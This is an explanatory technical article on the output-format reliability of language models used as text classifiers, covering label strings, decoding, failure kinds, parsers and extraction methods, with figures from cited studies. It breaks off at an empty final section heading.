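# Output-format reliability of language models used as text classifiers

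## Classifying text by having a model write the label

Text classification means sorting texts into categories from a fixed list. Examples include filtering spam, routing customer messages to the right department, and tagging patents by technical field. The older neural network method computes one number per category and picks the category with the highest number. With a large language model, a user can instead describe the task in ordinary words, list the categories and paste in the text, and the model writes the name of a category. A small program then extracts that name from the answer.

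Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, point out that having a model write the label suits projects where labelled data costs too much or the categories keep changing, since nobody has to train a new classifier after each change. ("Zero-shot" means that the model gets instructions but no worked examples.) However, instead of a category name, the model may write a sentence about the text or a word that is not on the list, and the program reading the answer may then find no usable label. Output-format reliability is the degree to which a model's answers are in a form that the program can read.

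### The parts of a generative classifier

A film review classifier might have three categories: "very positive", "neutral" and "very negative". These categories are the label set, and the exact text that stands for a category in the model's answer is its label string. The label string can be the category's name, but it doesn't have to be. A database might store the categories as 0, 1 and 2, while the designer has the model write "A", "B" and "C". Researchers call the mapping from category to text a verbalizer. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns each class a short, fixed string.

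The prompt is the text given to the model. For this classifier, it could read: "Classify the film review as very positive, neutral or very negative. Write the label and nothing else." The review follows: "I have seen it three times and would happily go again tomorrow." Human readers marked this review "very positive", so that is its gold label, the category that counts as correct.

The last part is the parser, the program that turns the model's output into a category. Suppose it accepts only the three label strings. It would then handle three possible outputs as follows.

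| Output | Can the parser map it to a label? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| very positive | Yes | Valid and correct |
| neutral | Yes | Valid but wrong |
| The reviewer loved this film. | No | Invalid |

A person reading the third output would conclude that the model had classified the review correctly, but the parser can't get a category from it. The output "neutral" is a valid label but the wrong one for the review. Wrong answers like this need different fixes from invalid answers like the third output. Clearer category definitions might correct the "neutral" and still leave the third output unparseable. If an evaluation counts both as errors and reports only the total, readers can't tell which fix the classifier needs.

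Whether an output counts as valid also depends on the parser. A strict parser rejects "Answer: very positive", while a lenient one that searches for a label anywhere in the output accepts it. The compliance rate, which is the share of valid outputs, so means little unless the parser is described too.

### How the model produces a label string

A language model processes text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, called the next-token probability. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, describe a loop in which the system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the system picks a special token that marks the end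 of the answer.

The simplest way to choose each token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It suits classification because the same prompt gives the same answer each time, unless small rounding differences between machines change which token is most probable.

A label string can take several tokens. In the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4 models, as Cook and Song note, "very positive" is "very" followed by "positive", so it shares its first token with "very negative", its opposite. The probability that the model writes a whole label string $y$, made of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, after a prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

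$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Programs usually add the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the same ranking and avoids multiplying many tiny numbers.

Some invented figures show what the formula implies. Suppose that after the film review the model gives "very" a probability of 0.70 and "neutral" 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over all other openings, such as "The". After "very" it gives "positive" 0.80 and "negative" 0.05. Then "very positive" has a probability of 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, "very negative" has 0.035 and "neutral" has 0.20. Together they make 0.795. The other 0.205 belongs to strings outside the label set, "very good" among them. (A full calculation also multiplies in the probability that the model stops after the label. A model that writes "neutral" and then starts to explain itself has not produced the bare label string.)

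Greedy decoding writes "very positive" here, which is a valid label. If the first-token probabilities were instead 0.40 for "The", 0.35 for "very" and 0.25 for "neutral", greedy decoding would start with "The" and probably go on to write a full sentence rather than a label, even though the two tokens that can start a label have a combined probability of 0.60.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable label even when its output is a valid label. Suppose the first token is "very" with probability 0.55 or "neutral" with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "very". If "positive" and "negative" are then equally likely, "very positive" and "very negative" each have a probability of 0.275, which is lower than that of "neutral". This seems to matter little in practice. When Cook and Song restricted the output to the label set, greedy decoding and a comparison of whole-label probabilities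 both gave a mean accuracy of 0.723 over nine models and five datasets.

### The alternative: a classification head

A classification head removes the writing step. The model reads the text and turns it into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and a small trained layer converts that state into one score per category. In the version that Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested, the layer takes the state $s$ at the last token and computes

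$$z = Ws + b, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

where $C$ is the number of categories, $W$ holds one row of weights for each of them, and $b$ holds one constant for each. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

For the film reviews, the head outputs three numbers, one for each category, so it can pick the wrong category but cannot produce anything else, such as "The reviewer loved this film." Its output therefore needs no parser. BERT and related models, which read a text in both directions and do not write, usually classify this way; the Stanford slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe such models as usually fine-tuned for classification. A head is less flexible than a generative classifier because someone has to train it on labelled examples. Adding a category means adding a row to $W$ and training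 again, whereas the user of a generative classifier edits one line of the prompt.

Both methods also cover multi-label tasks, in which a text may belong to several categories or to none. The film reviews are a single-label task because each belongs to exactly one category, but the same reviews could also be labelled by topic, and one review might have both "acting" and "music". A head gives each category its own probability between 0 and 1 and keeps the categories above a threshold, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney set at 0.5. A generative classifier has to write a list instead. Their multi-label prompt asks for the chosen labels in square brackets after the word "labels", with empty brackets if none applies, so the model must get both the punctuation and the label names right.

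### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label matches the gold label. For a given label, precision is the share of texts assigned the label that belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the label that were assigned it. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both are high. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels and computes one F1 score. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

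A classifier's accuracy can be much higher than its macro-F1. Suppose that six of ten film reviews are very positive, three are neutral and one is very negative, and a useless classifier writes "very positive" every time. Its accuracy is 0.6. Its micro-F1 is also 0.6, because micro-F1 equals accuracy in a single-label task as long as every answer is valid. Its macro-F1 is only 0.25, the mean of an F1 score of 0.75 for "very positive" and zero for each of the other two labels. The smallest model that Cook and Song tested, Llama 3.2 1B, also had a higher mean accuracy (0.245) than macro-F1 (0.175) when it wrote labels as plain text. The gap was smaller for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.801 and 0.795.

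### From T5 to instruction-tuned models

The practice owes much to T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer), a Google model. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) recast every language task as text in, text out, so that one model and one training procedure could serve for translation, summarization and classification. For film reviews, the input was a short tag naming the dataset followed by a sentence from a review, and the stored label 1 became the word "positive". They also rounded numerical similarity scores between 1 and 5 to steps of 0.2 and converted them to strings such as "2.6", which in effect turned the task into classification with 21 categories.

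Raffel and colleagues noted that such a model could write something outside the label set, such as "hamburger" when the only possible labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". They counted any such output as wrong, though they "never observed this behavior" in any of their trained models. However, they had fine-tuned T5 on each task, meaning that they continued its training on thousands of examples with the correct label string as the target. This training makes other outputs unlikely, so their observation may not hold for a model that first sees the label set in a prompt.

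Prompting became prominent with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could take on a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Prompting without examples (zero-shot) worked less well, because a model trained only to continue text tends to continue the prompt rather than follow its instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked their untuned model to translate the sentence "The dog runs." into French. It continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

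Instruction tuning is further training on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its correct response. FLAN is a model with 137 billion parameters tuned this way on more than 60 datasets, with ten templates written for each. To keep the test fair, the version of FLAN tested on a given type of task, such as sentiment, was tuned without any datasets of that type. On film-review sentences with two possible labels, where guessing gives 50%, the untuned model scored 51.0% zero-shot and FLAN scored 92.6%.

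The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model received GPT-3-style prompts, while FLAN received instructions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untuned model reached 92.3%. Five examples can hardly teach a model to recognize praise, so it could presumably tell good reviews from bad ones already, and the examples mainly showed it what kind of answer to give. Wei and colleagues suggested that worked examples may also convey the output format to FLAN, since they helped it most on tasks with large or complicated outputs.

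Earlier work had often used rank classification, in which a program computes the probability of each label string and picks the most probable label, without the model writing anything. Wei and colleagues found this procedure logically sound but imperfect, because a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and leave little for the word "yes" itself. They therefore ended each classification prompt with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers, much as the film-review prompt lists its three labels.

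T0, released a month after FLAN, kept rank classification. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on a broad mixture of prompted tasks. The prompts came from a public collection with 36 contributors, and many include a verbalizer, such as one that turns "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" into "yes", "maybe" and "no". T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. For tasks with fixed options, they chose the option with the highest log-probability. They did not correct for length, although longer options tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more numbers below 1. This rule cannot produce an invalid answer, so T0's accuracy on these tasks is no evidence that it would write the labels cleanly when generating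 freely.

Rank classification requires access to the model's token probabilities. A program that has only the finished text must search it for a label. Cook and Song describe simple string matching of this kind as common now that models generally follow format instructions. When their own parser could not read an answer, they counted it as incorrect, following the rule T5's developers had adopted for "hamburger".

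## How answers fail to be labels, and how often

Counting all unreadable answers as wrong is simple, but it hides large differences between them. One answer may contain the right label with a stray symbol attached, which a parser can remove. Another may contain no classification, so there is no label to extract.

### Kinds of failure

Stray text is anything the model writes around a label string. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had open models sort news reports of violence in Pakistan into 12 categories and told them to return the label "with no other text". Mistral-7B answered one report with "VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION" followed by a long justification. Stray text can also be a single character. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models answered moral questions with pairs of labels such as "+" and "-". Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave valid symbols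 but added Markdown escapes, the backslashes that keep a symbol from acting as formatting. A program had to strip the escapes before the answers could be counted.

Label drift occurs when a model writes something other than the exact label string it was given. The models in *Zero-MELO* (2026) classified small gestures in video clips, not texts, but they also had to copy label strings exactly from a list. GPT-4o mini wrote "Touching or scratching jaw" and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "Touch", neither of which was on the list. A model can also drift by translating the label. For example, when classifying a French film review, it might write "très positif" instead of "very positive". A person can usually trace a synonym or a translation back to the intended label.

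Working out the correct label from an answer is harder when the model invents a category. Halterman and Keith also had models label sentences from party manifestos by policy area. One sentence from a Canadian party promised immediate permanent residency to new spouses. Mistral-7B labelled it "IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE". The capitals, underscores and ending follow the format of the real labels, but the category does not exist. The gold label was "MINORITY_GROUPS", which nobody could guess from the answer.

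Sometimes the model gives two labels when the prompt asks for one. For a manifesto passage about financial support for poor students, Mistral-7B wrote "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", adding that the choice depended on the manifesto's focus. The gold label was "EDUCATION_POSITIVE". A parser that takes the first label it finds, as Halterman and Keith's did, records "WELFARE_POSITIVE", and the format failure is counted as an ordinary classification error.

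An explanation can also contradict the label. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), models classified threats to 5G mobile networks under STRIDE, which has six numbered categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. One threat lets an attacker locate a phone by matching two of its identifiers. A model answered "2, 3, 4, 5, 6", which is every category except spoofing. Its explanation described the threat as tampering, which is only category 2, and included the claim that "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat." A program that reads only the numbers would accept this answer.

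In a refusal, the model declines to classify. A model asked to label an abusive message for a content filter might answer "I can't help with that". Pourhanifeh and colleagues found no answer in which a model declined or admitted that it was unsure, but they did find blank answers and answers of "none". Another answer stated that "neither category belongs to the STRIDE model", but the "categories" were the two phone identifiers, which the model had mistaken for threats.

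Truncation happens when generation reaches its token limit before the answer is complete. Mistral-7B gave the label "VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION" and then a long explanation, which was cut off at the word "Therefore". The label was unaffected because it came first, but when a model starts with a preamble, truncation can remove the label.

In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024), Ahmed, Piovesan and colleagues asked four open models of about 7 billion parameters to label sentences from mobile network specifications as "Non-Security", "Security" or "Undefined". Because the labels are short, they limited each answer to three new tokens. Falcon and Mistral sometimes reached the limit with openings such as "Based on the" and "Understood. I will", before giving any label. With a higher limit, some of these answers might have included a label that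 a lenient parser could find. In a multiple-choice test with a limit of one token, some answers were just "The" or "Which".

Ahmed and colleagues did not count these failures, so their study shows what the failures looked like in 2024 but not how common they were. They also gave conflicting accounts of a third model, Llama-2. In their results section, they attributed its low accuracy of 37.5% mainly to badly formatted answers, but in their error analysis they described all its answers as bare labels.

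### Invalid outputs in STRIDE classification

Pourhanifeh and colleagues counted these failures in eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four were general Llama models from Meta, three were versions adapted to telecommunications (their names end in "Tele-it"), and one, Foundation-Sec, was adapted to cybersecurity. Each model classified six threats, and a threat could belong to several categories. The prompt asked for the applicable categories "without any additional details or explanations", and answers could be up to 100 tokens long.

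Each prompt contained either four worked examples or none, and was written with or without the model's chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models are usually trained with these markers, but the three Tele-it models had no template. This made 26 combinations of model and prompt.

Each combination ran once per threat with greedy decoding and ten times per threat with sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The sampling settings (a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9) favoured probable tokens and excluded the least probable ones. Greedy decoding produced 156 outputs and sampling produced 1,560.

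The researchers read every output themselves. They counted an answer as valid even if it included an explanation, which the prompt forbade, as long as it contained a clear STRIDE label and the explanation agreed with that label. They applied the same rule to invented references and program code. One model named three categories and then cited a telecommunications standard that the researchers could not find, but its labels were still clear enough to score.

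The outputs that they rejected fell into these groups:

- descriptions of the threat, or of STRIDE in general, that never arrived at a classification
- labels contradicted by their own explanation
- terms from outside the six categories, such as the names of network interfaces
- two or more classifications of the same threat that disagreed with each other
- blank answers, the word "none", answers that stopped too early, and strings of symbols
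- code or unrelated material with no usable label

They published their invalid output rate, the share of outputs that were rejected, for each combination of model and prompt. Converting those rates to counts and adding them for each model gives these totals.

| Model | Invalid, greedy decoding | Invalid, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 24 | 0 of 240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 24 | 3 of 240 (1.3%) |
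| Llama 3 8B Tele-it | 0 of 12 | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 25 of 240 (10.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 47 of 240 (19.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Tele-it | 0 of 12 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 74 of 240 (30.8%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Tele-it | 5 of 12 (41.7%) | 42 of 120 (35.0%) |
| All models | 16 of 156 (10.3%) | 200 of 1,560 (12.8%) |

Model size made the clearest difference. Under sampling, models with 8 billion parameters produced 3.8% invalid outputs, those with 3 billion 14.4%, and those with 1 billion 32.2%. The prompt also mattered. All 25 of Foundation-Sec's invalid sampled outputs came from the prompt with worked examples and no chat template, and the model produced no invalid outputs with its template.

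Pourhanifeh and colleagues concluded that chat templates generally help models keep to the format. The greedy decoding results support this conclusion. Among the five models that had a template, 2 of 60 outputs were invalid with it and 9 of 60 without it. The sampled results are less clear, with 64 of 600 outputs invalid with the template and 85 of 600 without it. The smallest Llama model, when given worked examples, had a much higher rate of invalid outputs with the template (70%) than without it (17%).

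The worked examples may have caused some of the invalid outputs. Under sampling, 18.2% of outputs were invalid with examples and 7.4% without them, although three of the 13 combinations with examples account for most of the excess. The instruction asked for a list of the applicable categories, but the examples marked all six categories with an X or an O, as in "S{X}, T{O}", so the prompt gave small models two different formats. The study did not test whether this mismatch caused the higher rate.

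Sampling raised the overall rate of invalid outputs only slightly, but it changed some individual results greatly. The smallest Llama model, with worked examples and its template, went from one invalid output in six under greedy decoding to 42 in 60 under sampling. Part of such a jump comes from the small number of greedy outputs, since with six threats a single invalid answer moves the rate by almost 17 percentage points. The sampled rates are based on more outputs but the same six threats, so they may not carry over to other texts.

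The rates also depend on the answers having been parsed by people. A strict program would have rejected every label followed by an explanation, but the researchers accepted these. They threw out contradictory answers, which a program that only searches for labels would have accepted.

Leaving invalid outputs out of the score can also make a poor classifier look good. Pourhanifeh and colleagues computed F1 on valid outputs only. Under greedy decoding, the smallest Tele-it model, prompted with worked examples, had the highest F1, 75%, although it gave valid answers for only two of the six threats. To correct for this, they multiplied F1 by the share of valid outputs, which cut the model's score to 25%. Llama 3.1 8B, whose outputs were all valid, had the best corrected score, 68.75%.

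### The legal-label test

Halterman and Keith designed the legal-label test to check a model's outputs without gold labels, which are needed to measure accuracy, and without anyone having to read every output. They worked in political science, where researchers define each category in a codebook, a document with definitions, clarifications and examples. The model receives the whole codebook along with the text. The test runs the model on a set of unlabelled texts and checks whether each output contains any label from the codebook. Before paying anyone to label data, researchers can tell from a low score that the model can't follow the basic instruction.

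Halterman and Keith ran the test on four open models, using the reports of violence in Pakistan. Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-8B did well on it and on two related tests, in which the model had to give the right label for a definition or an example copied word for word from the codebook. OLMo-7B did so much worse across the tests that Halterman and Keith dropped it from the rest of their study.

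The test looks for a label anywhere in the output, so an answer passes even if it contains two labels or follows the label with a page of explanation. The test also doesn't check whether the label is right. On the same dataset, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B had F1 scores of only 0.53 and 0.57 (averages over the categories, weighted by how often each occurs).

A good result on one label set may not hold for another. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers on three datasets and counted how many were non-compliant, a term they took from Atreja and colleagues' work on prompt design. They called an answer non-compliant if it invented a label or gave more than one. They allowed explanations, since Mistral-7B almost always added one.

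| Dataset | Categories | Answers read | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 24 | 0% |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 50 | 2% |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 62 | 45% |

The same model went from no failures to failing on almost half of the sampled answers. The long list of categories is one likely reason. The manifesto codebook had more than 5,000 tokens, against about 2,100 for the Pakistan codebook and 700 for the protest codebook. But the manifesto texts were also harder to classify. Many were sentence fragments, with a median length of 16 words, and could plausibly fit several policy areas. The comparison can't separate these causes. The manifesto sample also covered 50 categories with only 62 answers, so rare categories may have been overrepresented relative to the full dataset.

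### Rates in other models

Other recent failure rates for small open models are mostly lower than those for STRIDE. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify images. Its prompts asked for only an option number or a short class name such as "Class 1", because the models' natural answers were wordy. Across four datasets and both kinds of label, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the format in 99.1% to 100% of cases and InternVL3-8B in 89.6% to 100%. The two models are about the same size, so size alone does not explain the gap. In text classification, Cook and Song found that 0.22% of answers from Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, were unreadable, compared with 0.01% from Gemma 4 31B.

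The tasks help explain why these rates are so far apart. Wang and colleagues asked for one of five options, and their parser accepted the first number or class name that fitted the pattern. The STRIDE models could choose any number of six categories, and the researchers also checked the models' explanations.

Proprietary models also fail when they have to reproduce longer labels. The gesture study counted a clip as mismatched if any label the model returned for it did not exactly match one on the official list.

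| Dataset | Clips | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMiGUE | 4,534 | 0.79% | 6.18% |
| MA-52 | 5,586 | 7.89% | 3.49% |

GPT-4o mini was the more reliable model on one dataset and the less reliable on the other, so a compliance rate measured on one label set can't rank models in general. The failure rates in *Zero-MELO* are also higher than they would be for a single label per clip, because each model returned a ranked list and one invalid entry made the whole list count as a failure.

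*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a higher figure for language models used as judges. Fourteen models were asked to label other models' outputs as valid or invalid, and about 9.7% of some 193,000 outputs got no label because the judging model failed. Larger models such as Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4.1 left fewer outputs unlabeled than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo. The figure includes every failure that left a label missing, so formatting may account for only part of it.

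The lowest failure rate comes from the patent experiments of Yousefiramandi and Cooney, where the parser failed on one of 11,196 answers. They prompted GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6 without further training. For single-label classification, the template required only a letter, a tab and the label name. For multi-label classification, it required the bracketed list. They tested each model with no examples, with five examples, and with brief reasoning before the answer, which makes 12 runs on a dataset of 400 texts and 12 on a dataset of 533. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the one failure, on the multi-label dataset without examples.

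The experiment covered only 933 different texts, each used 12 times, and two label sets, with 5 and 14 categories. It is therefore weak evidence about a codebook with 142 categories, but it suggests that models of this class almost never produce an unreadable answer when given a short list and a strict template.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney gave the same templates to Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models from the STRIDE study. Without examples, its micro-F1 was 0.21 on the single-label dataset and 0.17 on the multi-label one. They scored unreadable answers as wrong but did not report how many this model produced, so its low scores could come from unreadable answers, wrong labels or both.

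When GPT-5-nano reasoned before answering on the single-label dataset, its micro-F1 was 0.323, down from 0.583 without reasoning. Formatting did not cause the drop, because the parser read every answer. The score amounts to about 129 correct answers out of 400, and the other 271 or so were valid labels for the wrong category.

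## Reading the label from the answer and scoring what cannot be read

Measured accuracy depends on the parser as well as the model. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the parser's effect by running several public parsers on the same outputs. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on mathematics, answered 500 multiple-choice science questions. This task is in effect single-label classification with letters as label strings. The earlier version often stated its choice in a sentence, such as "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The later version more often put the letter inside a typesetting command that draws a box.

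With two parsers that read only the box, measured accuracy rose by 30.6 percentage points after the training. With a third that also accepted letters in the running text, it rose by 1.0 point, and with a fourth that looked for a line beginning "Answer:", it fell by 1.8 points. Across 112 combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the largest and smallest gains differed by a median of 15 points.

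### Exact match and label search

The strictest parser removes spaces from both ends of the answer and accepts the rest only if it exactly matches a label string. It never confuses two labels, but it rejects answers for trivial reasons. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026), a study of two-word label sets, reports that Llama 3 wrote "TRUE" and "FALSE" when the label strings were in lower case. Ignoring case and skipping leading blank lines fixes many such failures. In one setting, the corrected parser read 85% of Llama 3's answers as "true", up from 25%.

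A lenient parser has to search for the longest label first. Otherwise, a search for "positive" can match part of "very positive" and return the wrong label, and "vulnerable" can match part of "not vulnerable". Matching only whole words prevents "safe" from matching inside "unsafe", but it doesn't help with "not vulnerable".

Even a careful search can't distinguish a label the model chose from one it only mentioned. The table shows the results of applying three simple rules to invented answers about a film review.

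| Answer | Take the first label | Take the last label | Accept only if one label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive. It is certainly not neutral. | very positive | neutral | invalid |
| It may sound neutral, but it is very positive. | neutral | very positive | invalid |
| It is either neutral or very positive. | neutral | very positive | invalid |
| This is not a neutral review. | neutral | neutral | neutral |

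The last answer defeats every rule, because its only label is one that the model rejected.

Halterman and Keith's parser took the first label. The parser in *ABCD* (2026) takes the last match of each pattern it tries, which suits models that reason before they answer. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) describes a parser for medical exam questions that returns an error if an answer contains several candidates or conflicting signals. Returning an error in these cases produces fewer false readings but more invalid answers.

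Many parsers use regular expressions (patterns that describe a form of text) to find a phrase that announces the choice. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five such patterns, tried in a fixed order, including "the answer is" followed by a letter. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that extraction errors were still common with a parser that used 12 patterns and scored "both A and C" as incorrect.

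The right scoring rule can also depend on the task. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had four language models sort scanned pages into 16 document types. In a separate test, they used pages that belonged to none of these types and offered "none_of_the_above" in the prompt as a seventeenth label. Mistral 7B often invented a label instead, such as "legal_document". They counted this as a correct rejection, although it would be an error in the ordinary task. Invented labels made up 53% to 64% of Mistral 7B's rejections, depending on the prompt.

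When an answer ran into the length limit, usually because the model was repeating itself, they accepted it only if one label accounted for at least 90% of the repetitions.

Researchers can check a parser by reading a sample of answers by hand. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 outputs per model this way and found that the parser handled at least 98% correctly for every model. If the model had made no choice, the parser was counted as correct when it returned nothing.

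### Parsing JSON

In JSON, a data format, an answer could read {"label": "neutral"}. A program that reads the "label" field ignores any label mentioned elsewhere. But one missing bracket can make the whole object unreadable, and the field can still contain a value outside the label set. Such values are one of the failure categories in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026). Some of the failed outputs in that study were wrapped in a code fence, the markup that sets off program code in a chat, and had a second fault inside it.

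Programs can repair some badly formatted outputs. In *Hidden Entity Detection from GitHub Leveraging Large Language Models*, Gan, Blum and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to classify web links as pointing to datasets, software or something else. Their program removed stock phrases such as "I hope this helps!" and joined separate JSON fragments into one list. With four worked examples in the prompt, it could parse between 85.8% and 96.9% of outputs, depending on the model and task. Without examples, it could parse only 18 of 733 outputs from Llama 2 7B in one task.

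The parser in *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) adds missing closing brackets to answers cut off by the length limit, which only completes the punctuation. If it still finds no usable field, it searches for telltale phrases and, for example, treats "thanks for" as the action "repair". The parser is then making the classification itself, so any error may have little to do with the model.

### Reading the first token

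A program with access to token probabilities can ignore the written answer. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of each label at the start of its reply, and picks the highest. This takes one step and always returns a label. It requires labels that begin with different tokens, so it works for "A" and "B" but not for "very positive" and "very negative". (Scoring whole label strings, covered under constrained decoding, avoids this restriction.)

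The first-token choice may also differ from the answer the model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 414 survey questions about public issues. On the survey questions, Llama 2 7B's first-token choice differed from its written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. On MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B.

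Refusals explained part of the mismatch on the survey, because first-token reading can return an opinion even when the model then refuses to answer. The prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the prompt's format example ended in "Answer: C", first-token reading chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced some of the mismatch to how the models begin their answers. Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models always began with a space token. The first token was therefore a poor indicator of the label, which lowered accuracy on MMLU.

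| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the choices slightly more stable when the researchers changed the questions, but the written answers were still more stable.

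All these models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. A later remedy is prefilling, where the program writes the start of the reply, such as "So the correct choice is", and the model continues it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that with prefilling, the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid letter 99.3% of the time for one model but 41.2% for another. It is therefore still necessary to check how often each model's first token is a valid label.

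Programs that compare only the first token of a written answer with the label can also fail when the tokenizer splits the answer into several tokens. Guo and Yuan found a setting in which a model answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but the parser recorded 200 errors because the tokenizer had split the word into "an" and "cient". Matching the text instead of the tokens recovered every answer.

### Using a second model to read the answer

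To measure the mismatch on the survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to match written answers to the options, training it on answers that people had already matched. The fine-tuned model was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for string matching. Without fine-tuning, Mistral 7B was 35% accurate, or 72% with four worked examples. Training on 80 answers was enough to reach 96%.

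Such an extractor may do worse on answers unlike those it was trained on. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues trained one on exam answers from Llama 2 and Mistral, and it was also more than 99% accurate on Gemma's answers. When they trained it on survey answers and tested it on exam answers, its accuracy was above 97% in most tests but fell to 87.8% on Llama 2's answers to questions with extra options such as "I don't know".

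Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained extractors on 26,900 answers. On classification tasks outside the training data, their 0.5-billion-parameter extractor extracted the label correctly from 92.8% of answers, and their 8-billion-parameter extractor from 95.4%. The regular expressions in LM Eval Harness, a widely used evaluation program, extracted it correctly from 83.8%, and GPT-4, prompted to extract the label, from 67.1%.

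The advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured only how often each method correctly marked answers as right or wrong. LM Eval Harness reached 97.5%, compared with 96.3% and 97.3% for the two extractors. This is probably because a wrong answer that is misread is often still marked wrong. A parser can therefore be adequate for measuring accuracy and still put many false labels into a database.

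More recent evidence suggests that a simple parser is usually enough if the prompt requires a fixed answer line. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether pieces of code had a security flaw. The first line of each answer had to be "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". Three other language models read the complete answers. Where a verdict line existed, the median rate per model at which their readings matched it was 99.9%, 96.8% and 99.9%, respectively.

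One large exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to stop it from refusing requests, for which agreement was only 63% to 66%. One of the three readers also tended to read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which lowered GPT-5.2's score (the share of before-and-after code pairs with both verdicts right) from 0.111 to 0.064.

About 5,200 answers had no verdict line. The three readers still assigned a verdict to all but 0.2% to 0.3% of them, with "vulnerable" making up 44% to 57% depending on the reader. Guessing would produce a nearly even split like this, although the split doesn't prove that they guessed. An extraction model can therefore make a compliance rate look almost perfect without showing that the original model made a choice.

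### Scoring invalid answers

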